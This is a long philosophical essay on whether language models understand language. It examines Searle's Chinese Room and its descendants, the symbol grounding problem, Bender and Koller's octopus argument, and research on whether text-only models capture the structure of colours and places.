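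In his abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to one thread of conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which remains the same cart even if computers around the world take turns running it. Chalmers says that these entities have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *Selfridge Lecture*, Lehigh University's announcement of a talk on the same theme, reports that he calls them "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves open whether they are more.

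The shopping cart is a good example of something that lasts while its hardware keeps changing, but it doesn't help with the question of understanding, because a shopping cart understands nothing. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes a related complaint, that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these systems and leaves experience out of his account.

Most users would probably say that they were talking to the character, such as the helpful assistant or the slangy young person who fooled many interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. Birch thinks the character is an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver may process one step of the conversation, and others in Virginia and Texas the next two, with only the transcript connecting them. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor passes a full transcript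 to the next and assures the patient that this makes them all the same person.

In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the doctors are different people, whereas two running copies of a model have identical weights and the same tendency to continue a given transcript in a given way. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, memories included, the claim would no longer sound absurd. They admit that this reply doesn't help when a company passes a conversation to a different model, as some do to save computing power on easy questions.

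Keeling and Street argue that the user and the model create the character in a chat together, so it was never inside the model. Two people playing Dungeons & Dragons similarly create a ruthless queen and a long-winded bard by keeping track of what each would think and do. Nobody could predict a chat by tracing every event in the chips and in the user's brain, but one can predict it fairly well by attributing beliefs and intentions to the character. Following Dennett, Keeling and Street take this to show that the character and its mind are "real patterns". Their example is the "glider" in the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of squares. The glider travels across the grid although each square only switches on and off. They stay neutral on whether characters are conscious.

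Searle could accept their predictions and reject their conclusion, since talk of a character's beliefs might be useful in the same way as talk of what an automatic door "knows". Their reply to Birch also assumes that mental states consist of computations, which Searle denies. And their account is awkward for strong AI, because it puts the character's mind partly in the user's brain. The ruthless queen can follow a conversation because the person playing her understands English. If a chatbot's character gets its understanding from the user in this way, it is poor evidence that the program produced any.

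Shanahan and his colleagues had raised another doubt about characters in 2023. As Keeling and Street summarise it, a model starts with many possible characters, and their number falls as the conversation adds things that later replies have to fit. Suppose a chatbot has been playing Cole's teacher and you ask what she had for breakfast. It may answer "rice porridge", but if you go back and ask again from the same point, it may answer "steamed buns". Apparently, what she ate had not been decided before you asked. Cole distinguished his two minds by their memories and beliefs, which he supposed came from the program and its database. If a language model makes up many of these details as it goes along, there is less of a definite person to do the understanding. Still, people also invent memories, and a character with a vague past might understand the question about breakfast.

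### Can the intuition be trusted?

Block remarked in 1980 that Searle's argument gets its force from intuitions that certain things don't think, and that we should sometimes overrule such intuitions. The doubtful intuition here is that nothing besides the man could understand. Searle relied on it when he mocked the bits of paper, and many readers will feel by now that the list of candidates keeps growing and that none of them understands anything.

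The Churchlands attacked Searle's argument in *Scientific American* in 1990 with the story of the luminous room. A person waves a magnet in a dark room. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so the person declares that Maxwell was wrong. The magnet does produce waves, but they are invisible because an arm can wave it only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, thinks Searle makes the same mistake by slowing a computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

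The story shows that when a process runs slowly and clumsily, we may fail to notice what it produces. It doesn't show that the Chinese room produces any understanding. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room understands no Chinese, because they thought it used the wrong kind of computation. Physicists also had good reasons to believe Maxwell regardless of what happened in the dark room. They can use his theory to calculate how fast a magnet would have to move to give off visible light. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much symbol manipulation, or what sort, would amount to understanding Chinese.

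Pinker also cites a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that humans think. Their intuition is as firm as Searle's, and it is wrong, but their mistake doesn't show that paper can understand.

Dennett, who called Searle's story an "intuition pump", thinks the room's slowness matters in itself. He argued in 1987 that a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to save itself isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. Maudlin disagrees, holding that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Searle was asking about understanding, which is different from thinking quickly. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

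Maudlin seems to be right about understanding. If Dennett's point about intelligence applied to understanding too, the slow room would be an exception to strong AI, whose defenders would have to restrict their claim to machines that run fast enough. If Maudlin is right, they can leave the claim as it is, but they have to accept that a man with a pencil, who may need years to finish one reply, could be producing an understanding of Chinese that he will never share.

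## Whether the argument reaches networks that learn from data

Searle modelled his room on Schank's hand-written programs, which relied on scripts for situations such as eating in a restaurant. ChatGPT runs on billions of learned weights instead of hand-written scripts. Some philosophers who think Searle was right about Schank's programs deny that his argument works against networks.

### Vectors instead of symbols

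The Churchlands thought that Searle's room used the wrong kind of computation. In their view, the brain transforms vectors rather than applying rules to symbols. A long list of numbers, such as the activity of the cells in the eye, passes through layers of connections that turn it into other lists. The philosopher Andy Clark took a similar position in *Microcognition*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, and thought that what matters about brains is their "variable and flexible substructures", which hand-written rules lack. Clark remained a functionalist, but he held that one has to describe a mind's functions in fine detail, at about the level of a neural network. He called this view "microfunctionalism".

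The detail might matter because the two kinds of system represent words differently. Schank's programmers could have used any squiggle for "hamburger", as long as they used it consistently. In a language model, the vector for "hamburger" resembles the vector for "sandwich", and later steps of the computation use that resemblance. No single number in the vector means much. *The Flashcard Sorter* (Brinz, 2025) quotes David Chalmers as arguing in 1992 that such "subsymbolic" systems are safe from Searle's argument, because their syntax and semantics are on different levels. The rules apply to individual numbers, while the meaning, if there is any, belongs to patterns across many numbers. A man who works through the numbers one at a time would then miss any meaning in the patterns.

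Searle can reply that a network running on a computer is also a program, and he wrote in 1980 that nothing in his argument depended on how Schank's programs worked. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) describes the classic artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a fixed number called the "bias", and switches on if the total is zero or more. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights 4 and −3, and the bias 2, the total is 8 − 9 + 2 = 1, so the unit switches on. Newer units replace the on-off switch with a smoother function but still begin with a weighted sum. A man with a pencil and a rule book containing an enormous table of the learned weights could do these calculations without knowing what the numbers describe.

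### Water pipes and a gymnasium

Searle had already encountered a more ambitious proposal, the brain simulator reply, from people at Berkeley and MIT. They imagined a program that copies every neuron firing in a native Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. If the program and the brain do the same thing at every synapse, the junction between neurons, it seems arbitrary to say that only the woman understands.

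Searle found this an odd thing for supporters of strong AI to say, since he thought their whole idea was that one can explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then gave the man in the room a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows the program to see which valves to open, and after all the right "firings" the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who claims that the two together do, he replies that the man can imagine the pipes and do all the firings in his head. Searle argues that the pipes copy only the "formal shadow" of the brain's activity, the sequence of firings, and leave out whatever property of real neurons causes understanding.

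In the original room, Searle could appeal to his own knowledge that he didn't understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the water-pipe version depends instead on an intuition that plumbing can't understand, since the man only operates the valves. Gottfried Leibniz had the same intuition about machinery in general three centuries ago. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine to the size of a mill and walking around inside, where a visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only squirts of chemicals, and we know that brains understand. Looking at the parts and finding no understanding there therefore can't be a reliable test.

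Searle's view also has the awkward consequence that someone with a damaged brain could lose all understanding of his own language while assuring his doctors that nothing had changed. Suppose Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one by one, and surgeons replace each with a device that sends exactly the signals the neuron would have sent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Searle operates the devices by radio from his room, following a program and unaware of what they do. The rest of Otto's brain receives the same signals as before, so he keeps talking normally. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, remarked in 1980 that a person in this position would presumably keep speaking but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle doesn't have to say which neuron's replacement makes the difference, because understanding could fade gradually.

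By 1990 networks had become popular, and Searle took them on directly. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, replaced the room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English. Each does the job of a node or connection in the network, and together they produce correct Chinese answers, although no one in the hall knows a word of the language. (The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had published a similar story in 1961. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.)

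Searle also argued that networks add nothing new computationally. A network's units work in parallel, but a serial machine, which does one thing at a time, can compute anything that a parallel machine can. At the time, most people ran their networks on serial machines. Two machines can compute the same answers by different methods, and the Churchlands cared about the method, but the man in the room can follow the network's own steps in order, keeping each result on paper until he needs it. If the Churchlands say that the parts must work at the same time, the men in the gym do that.

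The Churchlands suggested that a big enough gym might understand Chinese as a whole. Searle conceded that this was possible but said it would have "nothing to do with computation". This is hard to accept without further argument, because the only reason to expect the gym to understand is its organisation, which comes from the network. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, argues that Searle's versions of the argument for networks are fallacious. The leap from what each man lacks to what the whole gym lacks is easier to see than in the original, where Searle did all the work himself and, once he had memorised the rules, could claim to *be* the system, as no single man in the gym could.

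### The flashcard sorter

Brinz adapts the Chinese Room to language models. He claims that if Searle's argument works against programs with hand-written rules, it works against language models too, but he doesn't claim that the argument is sound.

In his story, a volunteer joins a university study that involves sorting cards printed with pictograms she can't read. A parcel containing boxes of cards arrives every day. In the first phase of her training, she takes out all the boxes except one. She follows the rules in a book labelled MODEL to fill a new box with cards, based on what is in the boxes she took out. She then compares her new box with the one still in the parcel, and uses a second book, labelled TRAINING, to rewrite the rules in the MODEL book according to the difference.

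In the second phase she takes out every box, fills several new ones and sends them back. There is no longer a box for comparison, but an extra card comes each morning, and the TRAINING book tells her how to revise the MODEL book according to the symbol on it. After that she puts the TRAINING book away and just sorts. Her job corresponds to the building and use of a language model as follows:

| The volunteer's job | The language model |
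|---|---|
| One card | One number in a vector |
| A box of about 12,000 cards | The vector for a word |
| A parcel of boxes | The prompt |
| The MODEL book | The weights |
| Comparing her box with the one in the parcel | Checking a prediction against the actual next token |
| The extra card each morning | A person's rating of an answer |
| The TRAINING book | The training algorithm |

Some months later the police arrest her. They say the pictograms are ancient Egyptian numerals and that she has been sending terrorists instructions for building bombs. She protests that she had no idea, but they produce evidence that she understood. Her boxes for "trigger" and "detonator" contain similar numbers. The twelfth card in a box tends to be high for men's names and low for women's. She changed the box for "trigger" to resemble either "detonator" or "stimulus", depending on the words that came before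 it. The MODEL book is in her handwriting, so she didn't just follow someone else's rules. Some of the boxes she trained on encoded pictures of bombs.

Each piece of evidence matches a reason that somebody has given for thinking that language models escape Searle's argument. They work on vectors rather than symbols, they learn, and some of them learn from images as well as text. The volunteer's work has all these features, and she still doesn't know how to build a bomb. Brinz states the result as a new version of Searle's argument:

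1. The flashcard sorter carries out the computation of an advanced language model.
2. The flashcard sorter doesn't understand the prompts or the responses.
3. Therefore carrying out that computation is not enough for understanding.

Brinz seems to have established his conditional claim. He says the new argument inherits all the problems of the old one, and the systems reply is one of them. The police were wrong to use their evidence against the volunteer, because they found it in the boxes and the books. They would learn more about wiring a detonator by working through the MODEL book than by questioning her. A chemistry textbook also contains information about explosives and understands nothing, but it can't answer questions its author never considered, as the MODEL book can if somebody does the sorting.

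Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that language models have refuted Searle's argument. It describes the models' vectors as positions on a map of meaning. If a map had only two axes, deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). A language model's map has thousands of axes, and "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree" on it. Searle's man had a manual that supplied the right answers, whereas the model began training without one and had to build the map to get its answers right. Nonzero proposes defining understanding as processing information with structures that do the same job as those the human brain uses when it understands. By this definition, language models already have some elements of understanding.

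The volunteer's boxes contain the same map, however, and it doesn't help her understand. Searle also let the man use any program, so his manual could consist of trained weights. Nonzero can reply that the room would then contain a map of meaning whether or not the man can read it. This is the systems reply again, though Nonzero can describe what the system contains in much more detail than Searle's critics could in 1980. Nonzero deliberately leaves conscious experience out of its definition of understanding, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks understanding requires experience.

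Bishop defends Searle's conclusion much more firmly than Brinz does. He holds that computers can't understand anything, and he attributes their errors to this rather than to the more usual explanation, a failure to grasp cause and effect. But if no computer understands anything, a system lacks understanding when it is right as well as when it is wrong, so the lack can't explain why it errs in some cases and not others. Bishop also objects that networks treat everything as a point in a space with measurable distances, and he asks what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" would be. There may be no such ordering, but a network can place the two far apart without ranking them.

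### Three thousand years for one token

Brinz's volunteer deals with a parcel a day. Nobody could run a real language model by hand at anything like that speed. A model that uses 49 billion weights for each token needs about 98 billion operations per token, because each weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition. A person who did one operation every second, without sleeping or making mistakes, would need about 3,100 years to produce one token. In eighty years, he would complete less than 3% of the work for the first token of his answer.

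Training would take far longer. If the training text had a trillion tokens, the same person would need about three million billion years, over 200,000 times the age of the universe, to make one prediction for each token. Making the corrections would take additional time.

These figures don't refute Searle, since strong AI's claim covers any system that runs the program, however slowly, and there is no reason to think that the man would start to understand Chinese after more than a thousand years of multiplication. The process also need not be slow. If eight billion people shared the work, each would have about twelve operations per token. They would have to wait for one another's results, since each layer of the network depends on the one before, but a Chinese gym of that size might produce a sentence in a reasonable time.

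The figures do make it harder to trust one's imagination. Most readers of Searle's story probably picture a man who glances at a page and copies out a reply, not one who does 98 billion sums. The difficulty is worse for Searle's answer to the systems reply, in which the man memorises everything. Reading 49 billion weights once, at one a second, would take over 1,500 years. A being who could memorise them all and calculate with them would be so unlike us that it is hard to be sure what he would understand.

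### A book of answers or a book of methods

The man who glances at a page and copies out a reply is using a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible question with an answer. Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse as well as its programmers, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own, because they had done all the thinking in advance. If he is right, good conversation doesn't prove that a machine is intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces its answers.

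Language models aren't lookup tables like Block's machine, though people sometimes dismiss them as if they were. In 2009 the computer scientist Hector Levesque used an easier task than Chinese to show why a working room couldn't contain such a table. In his "summation room", people outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the man inside has to pass back the total. There are 10^10 strings of ten digits, so 10^200 lists are possible. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could print a book with an entry for each list. A book that fits in the room and always gives the right total has to contain a method of adding.

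The same reasoning applies to text. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible prompts of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, which a table could leave out. But even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at any point, there would still be 10^20 sensible prompts of twenty tokens, and 10^100 of a hundred tokens, which is about the length of a short paragraph. A model with 49 billion weights (about 5 × 10^10) can't have memorised an answer to each of these, though it may well have memorised some famous passages. It must reuse the same weights for many different prompts, including ones that nobody has typed before.

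Levesque drew a stronger conclusion, that a man who memorised a workable book for the summation room would know how to add. This would be a counterexample to Searle's claim that memorising the rules would not give the man understanding. Levesque's conclusion is plausible for addition, at least in one sense of "know". Suppose the digits look like squiggles to the man and the book teaches him column by column which squiggle to write and which to carry. He can now find the total of any list. But he might not realise that the squiggles are numbers, or that he could use the same procedure to total the sheep in twenty flocks. Searle would say that he understands addition no better than the adding machine does. The conclusion is harder to defend for Chinese, because a method for producing suitable sentences about hamburgers is even further from knowing what a hamburger is.

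Having a method therefore rules out rote storage but not the Clever Hans objection, and it doesn't settle whether the system understands. A network that detects cows by the grass under them doesn't look up stored answers, and it can handle any number of new photographs, but it has learned the wrong method. One has to investigate what a particular network has learned, by testing it on unusual cases or by looking at what researchers have found inside the models.

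### Could the man learn Chinese?

Searle holds that the man could never learn any Chinese, because nothing in the room would let him work out what a symbol means. But a man who spent years with thousands of Chinese stories would surely notice some patterns, and Çağatay (2019), in *A Fair Version of the Chinese Room*, thinks he could eventually understand the stories.

Çağatay first considers showing the man a photograph of an apple with the Chinese word for it. The man would learn the word quickly, but Çağatay calls this version unfair because he already knows what apples are and is only attaching a new label. He therefore replaces the man with an alien who has spent her life in a windowless starship and has never seen a planet. She follows rules for answering questions in English about the Solar System, with some simple pictures that mean nothing to her. After some months she notices that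 "Venus" and "Saturn" go with "is a planet", that "the Moon" goes with "is a satellite", and that every satellite is the satellite of some planet. Once she has read that the Sun is bigger than Mars and Mars is bigger than a meteor, she can also infer that the Sun is bigger than the meteor. In the pictures, the bigger thing always has the bigger circle. Çağatay concludes that she understands "bigger than" just as we do and has at least a thin concept of a planet.

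The example relies heavily on the circles, although Çağatay says that pictures are helpful but not necessary. Without them, the alien would know only that "bigger than" puts things in an order, which is also true of "older than". Whether enough text could narrow the possibilities is part of the larger dispute about learning meaning from text alone.

Even if the alien learns English, that would do little to support strong AI, as Çağatay recognises. The alien is conscious and can reason, and nobody has shown that symbol manipulation alone could give a computer those abilities. Her failure to learn English wouldn't refute strong AI either. Çağatay compares it to the failure of a person who gets bad instructions for calculating Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). That wouldn't show that no computer can calculate them.

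The alien's learning also differs from a neural network's, because she improves her own knowledge while her rule book stays the same. Brinz's volunteer learns nothing herself but rewrites her rule book every day. If a language model gains understanding by learning, we should expect to find that understanding in the revised book or in the system that uses it, and the volunteer's ignorance is weak evidence about either.

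### Does a history of learning give states content?

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a state's origin affects what, if anything, it is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Searle in 1985 that adding machines don't literally add; we use them to add. In his view, genuine content comes from natural selection or from learning. He compared states without the right history to counterfeit money, which may match real money in every detail but didn't come from the mint. Philosophers illustrate the idea with "Swampman", a molecule-for-molecule copy of you created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He would talk just as you do, but on Dretske's view he would have no beliefs, at least at first.

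This counts against programs like Schank's, whose states have the contents their programmers chose. It may count in favour of networks, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske's account seems to allow content to an artificial system that gets the right history by learning. Suppose training strengthens a unit in an image network because its response to cows reduces the error. The unit's history then connects it with cows, and no programmer had to decide that it would stand for them. But if training strengthened the unit because it responded to grass, its history gives it a content to do with grass, whatever label the network outputs. On this view, a Clever Hans failure can concern what the system's states mean as well as its test scores.

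A language model's history is less direct. Training rewarded it for predicting tokens, and people who had eaten hamburgers wrote many of the documents it learned from. In Brinz's story, the police argue that a similar link gave the volunteer at least an indirect knowledge of bombs, because the cards came from real bomb-makers. Whether a link through other people's writing is enough depends on the details of the theory, and Dretske's view, as the encyclopedia summarises it, doesn't settle the question.

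Dretske's view is not a defence of strong AI. Suppose two files of weights are identical, but one came from training and the other from a faulty machine, by coincidence. Computers running them would give the same answers to every question. If history matters as Dretske thinks, only the trained network's states would be about anything. But both computers run the same program, so running the program wouldn't be enough for understanding, which is what Searle set out to prove.

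## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The man in the room can't find out what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means, and an obvious explanation is that nobody ever shows him a hamburger. The robot reply proposes giving the computer a body with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, so that it can learn as a child does, by looking at things and handling them. Dennett, Fodor, Boden and Rey have all defended some version of this reply.

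Searle thought adding cameras would make no difference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his reply, a ticker tape in the corner of the room prints binary digits from a video camera, though the man doesn't know where they come from. His rule book now tells him how to combine the digits with the Chinese symbols. This gives him more work, but he still doesn't know what a hamburger looks like. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes this as the view that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese".

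Fodor replied in 1980 that a man in a robot's head may be the wrong sort of link between hamburgers and a symbol, but that this doesn't show every link is wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right one would be. Suppose the robot goes on a rampage through Tokyo while Searle follows his rule book, unaware of what it is doing. We wouldn't blame him for the damage, and his ignorance of what the robot sees likewise seems irrelevant to whether the robot sees it. Searle's ticker tape argument is therefore only as convincing as his answer to the systems reply.

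The robot reply doesn't support strong AI even if it succeeds. The philosopher Tim Crane, who accepted a version of the reply in 1991, acknowledged that on this view thinking can't be just symbol manipulation, because the robot also needs the right connections with the world. If a computer needs those connections, a language model that has received only text may be missing something essential.

### A dictionary with no way out

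Harnad gave this worry its usual name, the "symbol grounding problem", in 1990. He asked how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, illustrates the problem. It could carry out typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks and cones, but only because Winograd had decided which simulated object each word stood for.

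Harnad's illustration was a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. When you look up a string of characters, you find only more characters, and looking those up leads to still more, without end. Someone who already speaks a language might eventually work out what the characters mean by guessing that the dictionary deals with familiar things. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that Harnad's hardest case therefore requires you to learn Chinese from the dictionary as your first language.

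His solution was to connect some words to perception. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes two kinds of inner representation that he thought would do this. "Iconic" ones are copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, and "categorical" ones keep only the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. A child who can recognize horses and stripes this way can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Most words could be learned from such descriptions, as long as enough others are learned through perception. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest from a dictionary.

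Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad, unlike Searle, asked only how a system's symbols could mean something, whether or not the system understood them. Harnad was optimistic that a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programs would achieve this. They don't think his solution works, because it connects the word "horse" to an inner image of a horse without explaining what makes the image about horses. Resemblance isn't enough by itself, because a photograph of a horse looks just as much like the horse's twin but is a photograph of only one of them.

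### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself.

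The argument behind the story goes roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns only from the form of language, that is, from the marks or signals themselves.
2. Meaning is a relation between those forms and what people intend to communicate with them.
3. Nobody can work out this relation from the forms alone, however many there are.
4. Therefore a model that learns only from form doesn't learn meaning.

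Bender and Koller expected that the octopus would have no sensible answer if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, since it had never come across coconuts or catapults. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer this sort of question plausibly, so in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. This removes some support for the claim that form isn't enough to learn meaning. A defender can still say, as Searle would, that good answers don't show that the octopus knows what a coconut is, but then a castaway could no longer test the argument.

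Bender and three colleagues gave the same criticism its best-known name in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and they argued that the models stitch together bits of language based on how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. This is a fair description of the older programs that linguists call n-gram models. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains that these predict a word by counting what followed the previous few words in a collection of text. They can't look back much further because the table of counts would become too large, as would a table of totals for Levesque's summation room. A neural network doesn't rely on such a table.

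The element of chance isn't much of an objection either, since people who begin a sentence could also finish it in several ways. Without it, the charge amounts to the octopus argument's claim that form contains no meaning. (The comparison is also a little unfair to parrots. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a parrot's squawks may mean something to the parrot, though probably not what the English words mean.)

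Whether that claim is true depends on what counts as meaning. A word's meaning something could require that it refers to something in the world, that a speaker can reason with it, or that she intends to communicate something by using it. Some of these can be present without the others. A tourist who reads "Where is the station?" aloud from a Hungarian phrasebook has asked about the station, and meant to, but she can't draw any conclusions from the Hungarian words. A language model can draw many conclusions, but it is much less clear whether its words refer to anything or whether it intends to communicate anything by them.

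### Borrowed reference

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models can refer to things, using an example similar to this one. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her maths teacher. She is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but her claim is still about Peano, the Italian mathematician. Her word refers to him because she got it from people who use it for him, even though she knows nothing true about him. A language model also gets its words from people who use them for things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, quote Mandelkern and Linzen's answer to the octopus argument, that models receive not just forms but "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

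This argument relies on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. An externalist can still deny that a machine's words refer to anything. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain kept in a vat, with a computer feeding it a virtual world, couldn't wonder whether it was a brain in a vat, because its word "vat" would have no connection with vats. But a language model is better connected to the world than Putnam's brain, because it receives text written by people who are in contact with the world.

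Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but say that borrowing a word requires an intention to borrow it. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, gave the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person isn't using the name to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general one to take part in a community's language, since few speakers could tell you that they have it. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have even this intention, but they see none that models can't.

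If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the octopus refers to coconuts as soon as it picks up the castaways' signal for them. That may be acceptable, because their view requires very little for reference. For the same reason, being able to refer to things doesn't bring a system much closer to understanding. Lucy can refer to Peano, but someone who knew every word only as well as she knows "Peano" would hardly understand anything.

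Coelho Mollo and Millière want a state inside the model to be about something, which takes more than using a borrowed word. Most philosophical theories of how this happens have two requirements. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution or learning must also have selected the state for carrying that information, as Dretske required. Smoke has no such history, so it can't misrepresent fire. Cells in the visual part of the brain evolved to detect edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

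Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models meet both requirements. Text carries information about the world because people in the world write it. This connection is indirect, but most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Selection is harder to establish. When a model is trained only to predict the next token, only wrong predictions about text count as mistakes. But developers also train chatbots on people's ratings, and they ask the raters to prefer true answers. On this account, if an internal state survives this training because it helps the model get facts about uranium right, its function is to carry information about uranium.

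Schüle doubts that the later training matters so much. He thinks it mainly controls the output and leaves the model's representation of language much as it was, and he observes that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. If he is right, two models could have almost the same inner states, yet on this account only the one that went through the ratings would have states about uranium. Someone who accepts Dretske's view of Swampman will be used to such odd results, but others may take this one as a reason to doubt the theory. Another problem is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the training may select for states that track their opinions about uranium rather than uranium itself.

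Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the right thing to ask about but thinks that no training history of this kind supplies it. He sees grounding as a "phenomenological achievement of organisms", which encounter a world that matters to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue only that a language model's states can be about things. They never claim that the model has achieved anything like what Cojocariu describes or that it understands anything, so their argument would answer Harnad's question but leave Searle's open.

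### Colours and places

Researchers have also looked for evidence that models trained only on text reflect the structure of the world. Colours are a good test because they have a definite structure, with red close to orange and far from green. A model that has never seen a colour might still have learned this from the way people write.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe such a test, which Patel and Pavlick reported in 2022. Patel and Pavlick showed language models some colour names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour, so that pure red is 255, 0, 0. They then asked for the codes of other colours and checked the answers against the true codes. GPT-3, the largest model they tried, did well, though it may have memorised some of the codes, since many web pages list them. Abdou and colleagues had avoided this problem in a 2021 study by comparing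 models' internal representations of colour words with a map of colours based on how different they look to people. They also found a correspondence.

Patel and Pavlick ran a similar test with directions. They made small grids of text characters in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". After a few examples, GPT-3 could apply the words to new grids and handle related directions it hadn't been shown, even when the researchers rotated the whole arrangement. Smaller models couldn't do this, and it would be hard to do by recalling text from a web page.

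The evidence about real places is weaker. In 2021 Liétard and colleagues tried to predict the coordinates of cities and countries, and whether two countries share a border, from several models' internal representations. They did better than chance with every model, and the larger models gave better results. But better than chance is a low standard for locating places, and the predicted locations could still be far from the real ones.

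The broadest comparison, which was not limited to one subject, was by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard in 2023. They compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images. They found fairly simple mathematical maps from the vectors for words to the vectors for pictures of the same things, and larger models matched more closely. Merullo and colleagues found that a similar map from an image network into a language model was often enough for the language model to produce accurate captions. Eichholtz (2023) reports in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* that Søgaard has proposed using such matches to make progress on grounding.

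These results count against the idea that text contains only arbitrary marks. They may not show that a model's "red" refers to red, because the same structure can fit many things. If four towns lie at the corners of a square, you can lay an unlabeled map of them over the towns in eight ways, by turning or flipping it, and the distances will be right every time. The map also fits four chairs around a square table. Something other than the pattern must make it a map of the towns rather than the chairs, such as the fact that a surveyor drew it while measuring the towns.

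Real colours and places are much less regular than a square, so fewer arrangements fit. Reading that a young elephant is bigger than an old mouse would help Çağatay's alien, who can't tell "bigger than" from "older than" by their order alone. More text keeps ruling out interpretations, but it doesn't rule out every set of objects with the same structure, and philosophers have known since the 1920s that such sets are easy to find. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that matching structure can help a model refer to a thing only if the model also has the right causal and historical connection with it. This seems right, and it means the colour studies support their case without establishing it.

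### What follows from what

Some kinds of meaning may not require reference. The word "and", for example, doesn't name anything. According to conceptual role theories, a word gets its meaning from the part it plays in thinking, and "and" is the easiest case. If you accept "it is raining" and "it is cold", you may conclude "it is raining and it is cold", and from that you may conclude either half. Someone who regularly reasons this way means *and* by "and". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models recover roles like these from the relations between words, so at least some of their words have meaning without any contact with the world.

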